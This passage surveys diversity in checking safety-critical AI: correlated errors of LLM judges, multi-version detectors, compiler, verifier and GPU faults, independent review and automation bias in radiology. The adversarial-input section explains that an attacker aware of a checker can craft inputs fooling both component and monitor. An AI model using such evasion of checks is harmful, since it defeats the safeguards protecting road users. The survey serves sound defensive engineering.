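The study also shows how flawed test questions can make models' errors look more alike than they are. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models did not have, or to a court ruling from after their training. One included the answer "thirty percent (10%)", a mistake the reviewers had missed. Models may all get such questions wrong without sharing a misconception. As models improve, defective questions also make up a growing share of their remaining "errors", which may partly explain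 why more accurate models make more similar errors.

Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models resembled one another more than they resembled weaker models from the same developer. But the researchers measured resemblance by raw agreement, so the strong models would have looked alike even if they had shared no errors, because they were all usually right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then

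effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation of their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

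All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9%), so a system that treated unanimity as proof would have accepted those 29 errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges made errors independently. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion.

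Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and found that using different model families, prompts or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors.

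### From exam questions to camera images

It is unclear how far these figures apply to a vehicle, because almost all of them come from multiple-choice questions, a limitation that Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Spiro instead asked three models from different developers for the probabilities of 568 real events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure exaggerates how much the models misjudge events in the same way, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave random probabilities close to 50% would also have highly correlated errors.

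Two models that both fail an exam question may choose different wrong options, but two driving networks that both miss a pedestrian have made the same error. For missed obstacles, agreement when both are wrong is therefore always 100%, and only the number of joint misses matters. A steering network outputs an angle, so a designer must also decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, and a small error can grow as the vehicle moves. Driving networks can also share data, bases and architectures, so their errors can have the same causes, but the percentages from exam questions can't be applied to them.

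*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) provides direct evidence on perception by comparing two ways of adding diversity in a driving simulator. The first ran a single detector on up to five forward cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, and the second ran up to five different detectors on the central camera's images. The table shows the average share of detections that every version got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections.

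| Versions | One detector, several cameras | Several detectors, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding a second detector removed as many shared errors as adding four cameras. The comparison is somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because Nagao and Machida used the central camera's view as the reference, and an object looks displaced or partly hidden when viewed from 60 centimetres to the side. The test also used 2,000 simulated images per camera from one virtual town, so results may differ on real roads.

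Nagao and Machida then tried every pair from a pool of seven detectors, three of them from the YOLO family. Two YOLO versions were both wrong on about 15% of detections, whereas the best pair, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7%. They conclude that detectors with different architectures share fewer errors. Their results mostly support this, but the worst pair, SSD and a YOLO version, were both wrong on 16%. A pair with different architectures is therefore worth testing, but its shared errors still need to be measured.

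A drawback of diversity was that the detectors disagreed more often. Exactly one member of the FCOS and SSD pair was right on 25% of detections, compared with 9% for the closest YOLO pair. If the vehicle braked at every disagreement, the more diverse pair would stop it far more often. A vote among several detectors avoids some of these stops, but it improved accuracy only slightly. The best group of up to five was a vote by four detectors, which scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector.

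Equal voting also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. Misreading a 20 km/h sign as 70 is dangerous, but confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing usually is not, since both signs warn the driver. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) therefore scored each possible confusion by its probability times its severity and gave more weight to networks with fewer dangerous confusions. They report that this reduced severe misreadings. The weights cannot help when all the networks misread a sign in the same way.

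### Inputs that fool both networks

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to make a network fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. The same input can also mislead networks with other architectures and training data, which researchers call transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that related architectures are vulnerable to similar alterations. If the component and its checker are vulnerable to the same alterations, an attacker who has studied only the component may defeat both.

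How often this happens varies between experiments. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), altered traffic signs designed to fool one recognition network fooled others in up to 74% of cases, but had limited success against a network with a different architecture. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examined networks that compare satellite images taken at different times. Most alterations lost most of their effect on a second network. The highest transfer rate, 27%, was between two networks that shared an encoder, the part that turns an image into features for the rest of the network to interpret. The rate for the same pair in the opposite direction was only 13%, so testing whether inputs designed to fool the component also fool the checker does not establish the reverse.

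Gao and colleagues found that three different traffic-sign networks voting together withstood altered images better than single networks did. This encouraging result fits the finding that inputs designed to fool one network are less likely to fool a network unlike it. But tests of this transfer only measure whether an input designed against one network also happens to fool another. An attacker who knows about the checker can design inputs to fool both, so the risk can be higher than the measured transfer rate. Even an input that fools only one network does some harm if the resulting disagreement stops the vehicle.

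### Making the second model different

Changing the developer or architecture is the easiest remedy, and the evidence suggests that it helps, but only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs written by twelve language models. Voting helped every model more when its programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of its own, while changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference. Even so, voting gave less than half the gain that independent failures would have given.

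Training the checker on different data should help when that data fills gaps in the component's training data. If the component does badly at night, a developer could collect night scenes for the checker and have different people label them under separately written instructions. Splitting one dataset in half would help much less, because scenes that are rare in the whole dataset are rare in both halves.

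Developers can also train the checker to disagree with the component by adding a penalty to its loss whenever both make the same error. But a good component makes few errors on its training images, so the checker has few examples to learn from. Penalizing all agreement rewards the checker for being wrong where the component is right, which causes false alarms. Differences learned on familiar images may also disappear on new ones. According to Goel and colleagues, making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is an open problem.

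Using a different sensor changes the information available to the second model, while training it differently on the same images does not. A network that reads lidar points could learn to tell a child from a cardboard box by shape, which the simple lidar program cannot do. However, it may still be trained on the same labels as the camera network and, like that network, perform poorly in fog.

Evidence can also come from sources other than sensors. Manrique and colleagues argue that grounding answers in legal sources would improve reliability more than consensus among models. They did not test this, since all the models had to answer from memory, but the way they marked the answers gives it some support. Two language models marked the free-text answers against references written by experts, and their ranking of the 15 models closely matched that of human experts who did not know which model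 had written each answer. Unlike the judges that favoured similar models, these judges were given the right answer. Individual marks may still have been wrong, and a vehicle has no expert's answer to consult, but it could give its checker other evidence, such as a map that shows where the traffic lights are.

The checker must also use the extra evidence properly. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which commercial legal tools that look up sources before answering still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

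## Diverse tools and hardware

A well-trained network can still give a wrong output in the vehicle. Several programs rewrite it between training and use, and a processor then performs an enormous number of calculations for every image. A fault in any of these programs or in the processor can change the output, even if the developers tested the original network thoroughly. A second tool that does the same job can reveal such faults, because two correct tools should give nearly the same result.

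### From the training framework to the processor

Developers train a network in a framework, a software library that calculates the loss and adjusts the parameters. A converter translates the trained network into an exchange format such as ONNX, which other tools can read. A compression tool then stores the network's numbers with fewer digits, often as 8-bit integers, so that it runs faster. Finally, a compiler or an inference engine (a program that runs trained networks) turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. The table gives one possible fault for each step.

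| Step | Possible fault | Effect on the obstacle network | Second tool that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | The image loader swaps red and blue | The network learns the wrong colours and misses brake lights on the road | Another framework with its own loader, repeating a few training steps |
| Conversion | The converter misreads the settings of one layer | Boxes appear in the wrong places | The original network, run in the training framework |
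| Compression | The tool allows too narrow a range for some values | The network misses objects in unusual light | The uncompressed network |
| Compilation | The compiler rearranges a calculation incorrectly | The output is wrong, perhaps only for certain images | A second compiler, or a slow interpreter that rearranges nothing |
| Processor | A circuit multiplies some numbers incorrectly | Obstacles vanish or jump | A second processor |

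The compression fault is easy to introduce by accident. Suppose a certain value never exceeds 4 in the tool's sample images, which were taken by day, so the tool divides the range from 0 to 4 into 127 steps. A value of 1 is then stored as 32 steps, or 1.008, which is close enough. But if headlights at night produce a value of 9, it is stored as 4. Comparing the compressed and uncompressed networks on more daytime images would not reveal the fault.

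Engineers can check several steps at once by running the original network and the finished one on the same recorded images. If the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, engineers compare the intermediate versions to find which step caused the difference. This check does not reveal faults in the training framework, because they change what the original network learns and the later tools preserve those changes. It also misses faults in the image loader if both versions use the same one.

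### Two compilers on the same inputs

The network file defines the output for every possible image, apart from rounding, even though nobody can write down in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can therefore compare two inference engines without human labels, using as many images as they like, including random ones. Testers of conventional compilers similarly generate random programs, compile each with several compilers and compare the results. They have found hundreds of bugs in C compilers this way, many of them deep in the parts that speed up programs, where compilers differ most.

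A second compiler protects against mistakes in translation, but not against mistakes in the program being translated. Changing the programming language likewise did not help in the 2026 repeat of the launch-interceptor experiment. Comparing two tools' outputs also misses any fault the tools share. For example, two inference engines with different names may call the same math library from the chip's manufacturer.

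### Two verifiers with one library

A shared library has caused wrong results in neural-network verifiers. These programs try to prove that a property holds for every input in a range, for example that changing each pixel value by up to 0.2 never alters the network's answer. A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to expose because that requires finding a counterexample the verifier missed.

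*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. One set of problems concerned vision transformers, networks that process an image in patches. No tool found a counterexample, and the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver.

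Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers without relying on other verifiers by building problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right one around them. The chosen points lay so close to the boundary between two answers that standard searches could not find them. This produced 206 properties known to be false. The table shows how many of them each verifier wrongly marked as proved on the three kinds of network where errors occurred.

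| Kind of network | False properties | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With the tanh function | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | Not supported | 19 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different teams, but they "proved" the same ten false properties. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to calculate the limits of each layer's output. An average-pooling layer moves a small window across the image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong limits without any warning when it moved by less. With another search method, the two tools gave seven and four false proofs instead of ten each. The library's developers have since fixed the fault, but the cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect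 its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

An engineer who compared only α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have taken their agreement as confirmation. Adding PyRAT would not have helped much. It gave no false proofs, but it also found no counterexamples on these networks, and an inconclusive result does not contradict another tool's false proof.

VNN-COMP has the same difficulty. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organizers generally do not know the right answers. When tools disagree, a claim that a property is false counts as correct only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. An incorrect result loses a tool 150 points, as many as it earns for 15 correct ones, but a false proof goes unpenalized if no competitor finds a counterexample. The list of entrants shows that α,β-CROWN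 and NeuralSAT still share at least one component, Gurobi.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

The verifier itself is usually too large and changes too often for engineers to prove that it contains no faults. Some verifiers instead write out their proof so that a small separate program can check it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that this helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

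*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) contains an example small enough to check by hand. Many networks are built from neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Take two of them, with

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4),

where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The claim is that z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 1/2. The verifier supplies four inequalities and a multiplier for each:

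- z₁ ≤ x₁/4, multiplied by 1
- z₂ ≤ x₂/4, multiplied by 1
- x₁ ≤ 1, multiplied by 1/4
- x₂ ≤ 1, multiplied by 1/4

The checker first confirms the inequalities. The last two are given. The first two hold because the neuron's output never exceeds x/4, and equals it only at x = 0 and x = 1. The checker then multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. The terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, which leaves z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. If a bug had made the verifier supply 1/5 instead of 1/4, the terms would not have cancelled and the checker would have rejected the proof. The checker does not have to find suitable inequalities and multipliers, which is the hard part.

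In a larger network, a straight line is often too rough a limit for a neuron. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the neuron's input is positive, and may split each case again. Twenty splits can produce over a million cases, so the proof can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this proof as a tree with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. The checker must confirm each list and check that the branches cover every case. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for one check grows only in proportion to the size of the inequalities and numbers involved. A checker that uses exact fractions also avoids the rounding errors of the solver that found the proof.

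The checker can itself be wrong. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used rounded numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024) rebuilt it in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove that their code is correct. The method is not yet available for most verifiers, although *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

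The checker must also parse the network file itself. If it relied on a library with the auto_LiRPA fault to interpret an average-pooling layer, it would correctly check a proof about the wrong network. Even a valid proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the vehicle runs a compressed and compiled version of the network on a chip.

### Lockstep and different processors

The simplest way to check a processor is to run an identical one in lockstep with it. Both run the same program on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their results at every step. If radiation flips a bit in one processor, the results differ and the circuit raises an alarm. Designers sometimes run the second processor slightly behind the first, so that a voltage spike does not disturb both at the same point in the program.

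Lockstep catches random faults because they rarely affect both processors in the same way, but a design fault is present in both. If a model of processor multiplies certain numbers incorrectly, both members of the pair make the same error. The second channel needs a different model of processor to expose the error, or at least a different number format that uses other circuits on the chip. A different processor normally also needs its own compiler, which adds protection against compiler faults.

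| Fault | Lockstep pair | Different processors and compilers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation or wear in one chip | Detected | Detected if the effect is large enough |
| Design fault in one processor model | Missed | Usually detected |
| Fault in one compiler | Missed | Usually detected |
| The network misreads the scene | Missed | Missed |

Using diverse compilers and processors doesn't help when the network mistakes the man in the white coat for part of a van. The error is in the network's parameters. Multiplying and adding them correctly for that image gives a 98% confidence in "van", so every sound compiler and processor will reproduce that result.

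### Silent data corruption

Wear and manufacturing defects can make a chip return wrong results without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The best evidence comes from data centres that train language models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ByteDance ran over 35 million GPU-hours of training. It found 18 incidents, about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which the researchers traced to 13 faulty GPUs.

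*SDCs in the Wild*, a second ByteDance study (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites figures from Meta that imply about one silent data corruption per 3.2 million hours. Both rates are hundreds of times higher than the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour that civil aviation requires. They cannot be applied directly to a vehicle, because its chips and workload are different and many corrupted values would do no harm. But they make it hard to assume that an AI chip always calculates correctly.

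Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment had revealed only a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Temperature, clock speed and the chips' own error reports looked normal. Error-correcting codes did not help because they protect stored data, and these errors occurred during calculation. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues report a higher detection rate of about 70% for standard diagnostics, so the rate seems to depend on the test and the defects.

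The faults are hard to find because they depend on the data. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculations that had first raised suspicion, the error recurred between every time and once in a hundred million attempts, depending on the GPU.

Four of the GPUs multiplied matrices (tables of numbers) correctly in both 16-bit formats but failed in other formats. One failed only in the 32-bit format, one failed only in the 64-bit format, and two failed in both of these and with 8-bit integers. Comparing 32-bit results with 16-bit results would therefore have exposed three of the four, provided the errors were larger than the normal rounding difference. Comparing 32-bit results with 8-bit results could have been less useful on the last two GPUs, because both calculations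 were faulty.

A cheaper check calculates the same total in two ways. Suppose a chip multiplies these two matrices:

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums also gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second total would have been 97 and the check would have failed. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the check needs only a few thousandths of the work of the multiplication.

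With low-precision numbers, ordinary rounding can also make the totals differ. Lei and colleagues therefore use the higher precision with which GPUs add up products internally, then repeat any suspicious calculation and check whether the results match exactly. Their system slowed training by 0.86%. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, instead runs every operation twice, which adds 3% to 14% overhead. Repetition works well for intermittent faults, but it misses errors that a chip makes the same way both times.

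Researchers often test such checkers by flipping single bits. In simulations of a GPU's circuits, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, so a checker that passes the single-bit test may do worse on real defects.

Corruption during training can also damage the network itself, and the damage may be hard to notice. When Zheng and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. A lockstep pair in the vehicle would not detect this damage, because both processors would run the same damaged network and produce the same outputs.

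### When two correct channels disagree

Different processors and programs often give slightly different results even when both work correctly, because computers round numbers. Suppose two inference engines add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 to get an obstacle score, and round to three significant digits after each step. The vehicle brakes if the score is at least 1.005. If one engine adds the numbers in that order, it gets 1.00 and the vehicle doesn't brake, but if the other adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01 and the vehicle brakes.

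| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| First addition | 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, rounded to 1.00 | 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008 |
| Second addition | 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, rounded to 1.00 | 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, rounded to 1.01 |
| Decision | Drive on | Brake |

Both engines follow the rules of arithmetic and their results differ by only 0.01, but they reach opposite decisions. This is called the consistent comparison problem. It can also affect two defect-free GPUs of the same type, because they may add numbers in a different order each time. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order, with almost no slowing, so that any difference between two GPUs indicated a defect. Integer calculations avoid the problem because adding whole numbers requires no rounding. The results of processors with different number formats usually cannot be made to match exactly.

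Bishop describes a more serious form of the problem in railway signalling, where several answers may be right. Suppose three trains approach a junction that can take only two, and three programs each hold back a different train. Each program's choice is safe, but every train gets two of the three votes to proceed, so a voter that decides each signal separately would let all three go.

One remedy is to make the programs agree on a common value before each important decision. This restricts how differently the programs can work, and an error in the common value affects them all. Knight and Leveson similarly gave the students who wrote their 27 programs the same function for comparing numbers, because rounding differences had made correct programs look faulty in an earlier experiment. The function removed these false disagreements but also gave all the programs a shared part.

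Small disagreements sometimes need no remedy. Bishop notes that if a reactor is right at the limit for a shutdown, either decision is acceptable, and a disagreement only delays the shutdown until conditions change a little further.

The usual solution is a tolerance, a difference below which two outputs count as equal. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 would treat the scores of 1.00 and 1.01 as equal, though the vehicle would still need a rule for which one to act on. Comparing the final decisions this way would not work, because "brake" and "drive on" do not differ by a small amount.

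Any real error smaller than the tolerance also passes. Suppose two programs' estimates of the distance to an obstacle may differ by one metre, and the program in control places the obstacle 0.9 metres too far away. The vehicle starts braking 0.9 metres too late and, slowing at 6 metres per second squared, is still moving at √(2 × 6 × 0.9), or about 3.3 metres per second, when it reaches the obstacle. Such errors occur in practice. One of the defective GPUs at ByteDance changed results by less than 0.001, and when researchers tested the reactor programs from England, Norway and Finland against each other, one of the two faults they missed was a calculation error within the tolerance.

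A tolerance in the wrong place can make two contradictory answers correct. Suppose a network returns its input x unchanged, and one verifier correctly proves that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. If the rules let inputs fall outside that range by up to 0.0001, another verifier could correctly submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier VNN-COMP rules allowed this kind of contradiction. Since 2026, inputs must satisfy the input conditions exactly. A counterexample that misses the output conditions by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

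### The slats and flaps of the Airbus A310

The A310's slat and flap control system combined diverse hardware with a tolerance for small or brief disagreements. Slats and flaps are movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. Knight and Leveson describe two control programs that ran on different, unsynchronized microprocessors. The system continuously compared their outputs and disconnected if the difference stayed above a set threshold for a set time.

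The threshold allows for rounding differences and the delay for timing differences. If the commanded flap angle changes by 2 degrees per second and one computer is a tenth of a second behind, the outputs differ by 0.2 degrees although both are right. A sudden change in the pilot's command could cause a larger difference that disappears once the slower computer catches up.

These allowances also let some errors through. With a threshold of 0.5 degrees, a constant error of 0.4 degrees would never cause a disconnection. A much larger error would also pass if it lasted less than the delay, but slow-moving flaps cannot go far in that time. The elevators on the A330 near Learmonth responded much faster, and the aircraft was already pitching down when its monitor raised a fault.

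The A310 could also disconnect safely without identifying which computer was wrong, because backup procedures allowed the crew to continue the flight and land. A car on a motorway would need a fallback to do the same.

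## Diverse staff and human reviewers

People check learned components in two roles. Engineers and testers assess the whole system before it goes into use, and their mistakes can affect every vehicle in a fleet. Reviewers check individual outputs, such as a network's classification of an X-ray as healthy. They often have little time, and the network's answer may influence their judgement.

### Independent verification and validation

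Large projects often have their software assessed by a separate organization, a practice known as independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification asks whether the developers have built the product according to its requirements, and validation asks whether it is the right product for the job. The standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence, which NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains:

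- Technical independence means that the assessors use their own expertise to judge the developers' processes and products.
- Managerial independence means that the assessors belong to a separate organization and decide for themselves which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence means that an organization other than the developer controls the assessors' budget.

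Suppose a car manufacturer's test team has its own simulator but reports to the manager responsible for the launch date. The team has technical independence, but the manager can tell it to skip the night-time tests. If the team reports to someone else but is paid from the project's budget, the manager can cut its funding when the project falls behind. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V just when they should expand it. NASA funds its IV&V programme centrally, although projects may also pay for services directly.

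How much independence a project needs depends on the consequences of failure. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for Category 1 projects, the agency's highest category, and for certain others.

### Which tasks to separate

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that conventional aviation already does verification well, and they know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to the requirements. In the 737 MAX crashes, the developers had not dealt with the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. An independent team that only checks a network against the developers' requirements would therefore miss the kind of mistake that has mattered most in aviation.

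For a learned component, the labels and test cases also help define what counts as correct. The table lists the main tasks and why different people should do them.

| Task | Separate it from | Mistake this can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | Training the network | The team leaves out objects that its network detects badly |
| Labelling the test images | Labelling the training images | The same wrong label appears in both sets, so the network passes |
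| Training the network | Choosing the test cases | The team adjusts the network until it passes those particular tests |
| Building the checker | Training the network | The checker's programmer copies a wrong assumption about the sensors |
| Choosing the test cases | Building the checker | The tests contain only failures that the checker can catch |

A team can overfit to a test without meaning to. Suppose it retrains its network 20 times and tests each version on the same 1,000 obstacles. If every version really misses 2% of obstacles and the results differ only by chance, the best version will probably miss about 12 of the 1,000 instead of 20. The team would choose that version and report a miss rate of 1.2%. A separate test team can prevent this by testing the chosen version on new cases kept secret from the developers. The testers still need the developers' design documents to find likely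 weaknesses, but they should not share information with the developers until the test is over.

### Forcing teams to differ

Separate teams can still repeat a mistake, as the student programmers did in 1986. If labellers and testers both use a definition of "obstacle" that leaves out overhanging beams, both will ignore the beams, even when the testers have their own manager and budget. Engineers who learned the same methods are also likely to overlook the same hazards.

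A manager can force a difference between teams by giving them different methods or information. For example, one team could work through the design and list how each part might fail, while another lists hazards from police crash reports without seeing the first team's list. The crash reports might include a collision with an overhanging beam, even if nobody had thought to mention such beams in the requirements.

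NASA reports that assessors found new problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both began operating, although the agency's best engineers had worked on them. It credits the discoveries to new methods, tools and perspectives. However, it does not compare these assessors with a second team using the old methods, so some of the problems may have been found only because more people looked.

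Reviewers who see one output at a time cannot replace an assessment of many outputs together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had used the program routinely without noticing, because an error rate is hard to see from one patient at a time.

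### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but medicine also has many examples. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

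If a reviewer sees the component's answer first, a wrong answer can mislead them into making a mistake. The reviewer and the component then fail together more often, which lowers the reviewer's coverage, even if the reviewer is very accurate when working alone.

Sánchez describes an experiment, led by Thomas Dratsch, that measured how readily radiologists follow wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

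| Readers' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers caught fewer than half of the supposed AI's errors. The drop overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones probably helped readers too, and the comparison does not include readings without any suggestion. Real systems are also wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the readers' answers.

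A smaller study did compare the same readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases both ways. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AI can therefore mislead readers by leaving out a mark as well as by placing a wrong one. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a clinic.

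Warnings and training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

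People also defer to other people. In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's answer is therefore not independent either. Reviewers can also be too sceptical and reject correct advice because it comes from a machine. Given both problems, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, questions the assumption that people and AI will catch each other's errors.

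### Computer-aided detection and the MASAI trial

In the late 1990s, US clinics began using computer-aided detection, an early form of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 US mammograms read with and without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, so it brought no measurable benefit. The comparison was not randomized, and modern networks are much more accurate than those programs.

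The best evidence on current systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

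*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed within about two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which is within the 20% increase the trial had set as the limit for calling AI support no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

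Automation bias only does harm when the AI is wrong, so radiologists can still do better overall when they see the AI's marks, as they did in MASAI. Suppose an AI system marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. Without its help, a reader finds 64 of the 85 and 11 of the 15, or 75 in total. With the marks, the reader finds 80 of the 85 but only 6 of the 15, or 86 in total. That is 11 more cancers, even though the reader catches 40% of the AI's misses instead of 73%. MASAI measured the combined result and did not separately report how well radiologists caught the AI's misses.

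The trial used one AI system in one country. Most of its radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, and experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead in Dratsch's experiment. Nobody yet knows how AI support affects deaths from breast cancer.

### Three review procedures

A human reviewer can judge every case before seeing the machine's answer, judge every case with the answer in view, or judge only the cases where two other judgements disagree. Suppose the network that maps roadside barriers overnight gets 100 of 10,000 map sections wrong. A reviewer who marks the barriers before seeing the network's map catches 70 of the errors, while one who sees the map first catches 40. These rates are close to the 71% and 39% in the eye-tracking study. For the third procedure, suppose a second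 program disagrees with the network on 60 of the 100 wrong sections and on 300 correct ones. The reviewer sees only these 360 sections and recognizes 70% of the 60 errors.

| Procedure | Sections the reviewer examines | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges first | 10,000, in full | 70 | 30 |
| Reviewer sees the network's map first | 10,000, probably faster | 40 | 60 |
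| Reviewer sees only disagreements | 360 | 42 | 58 |

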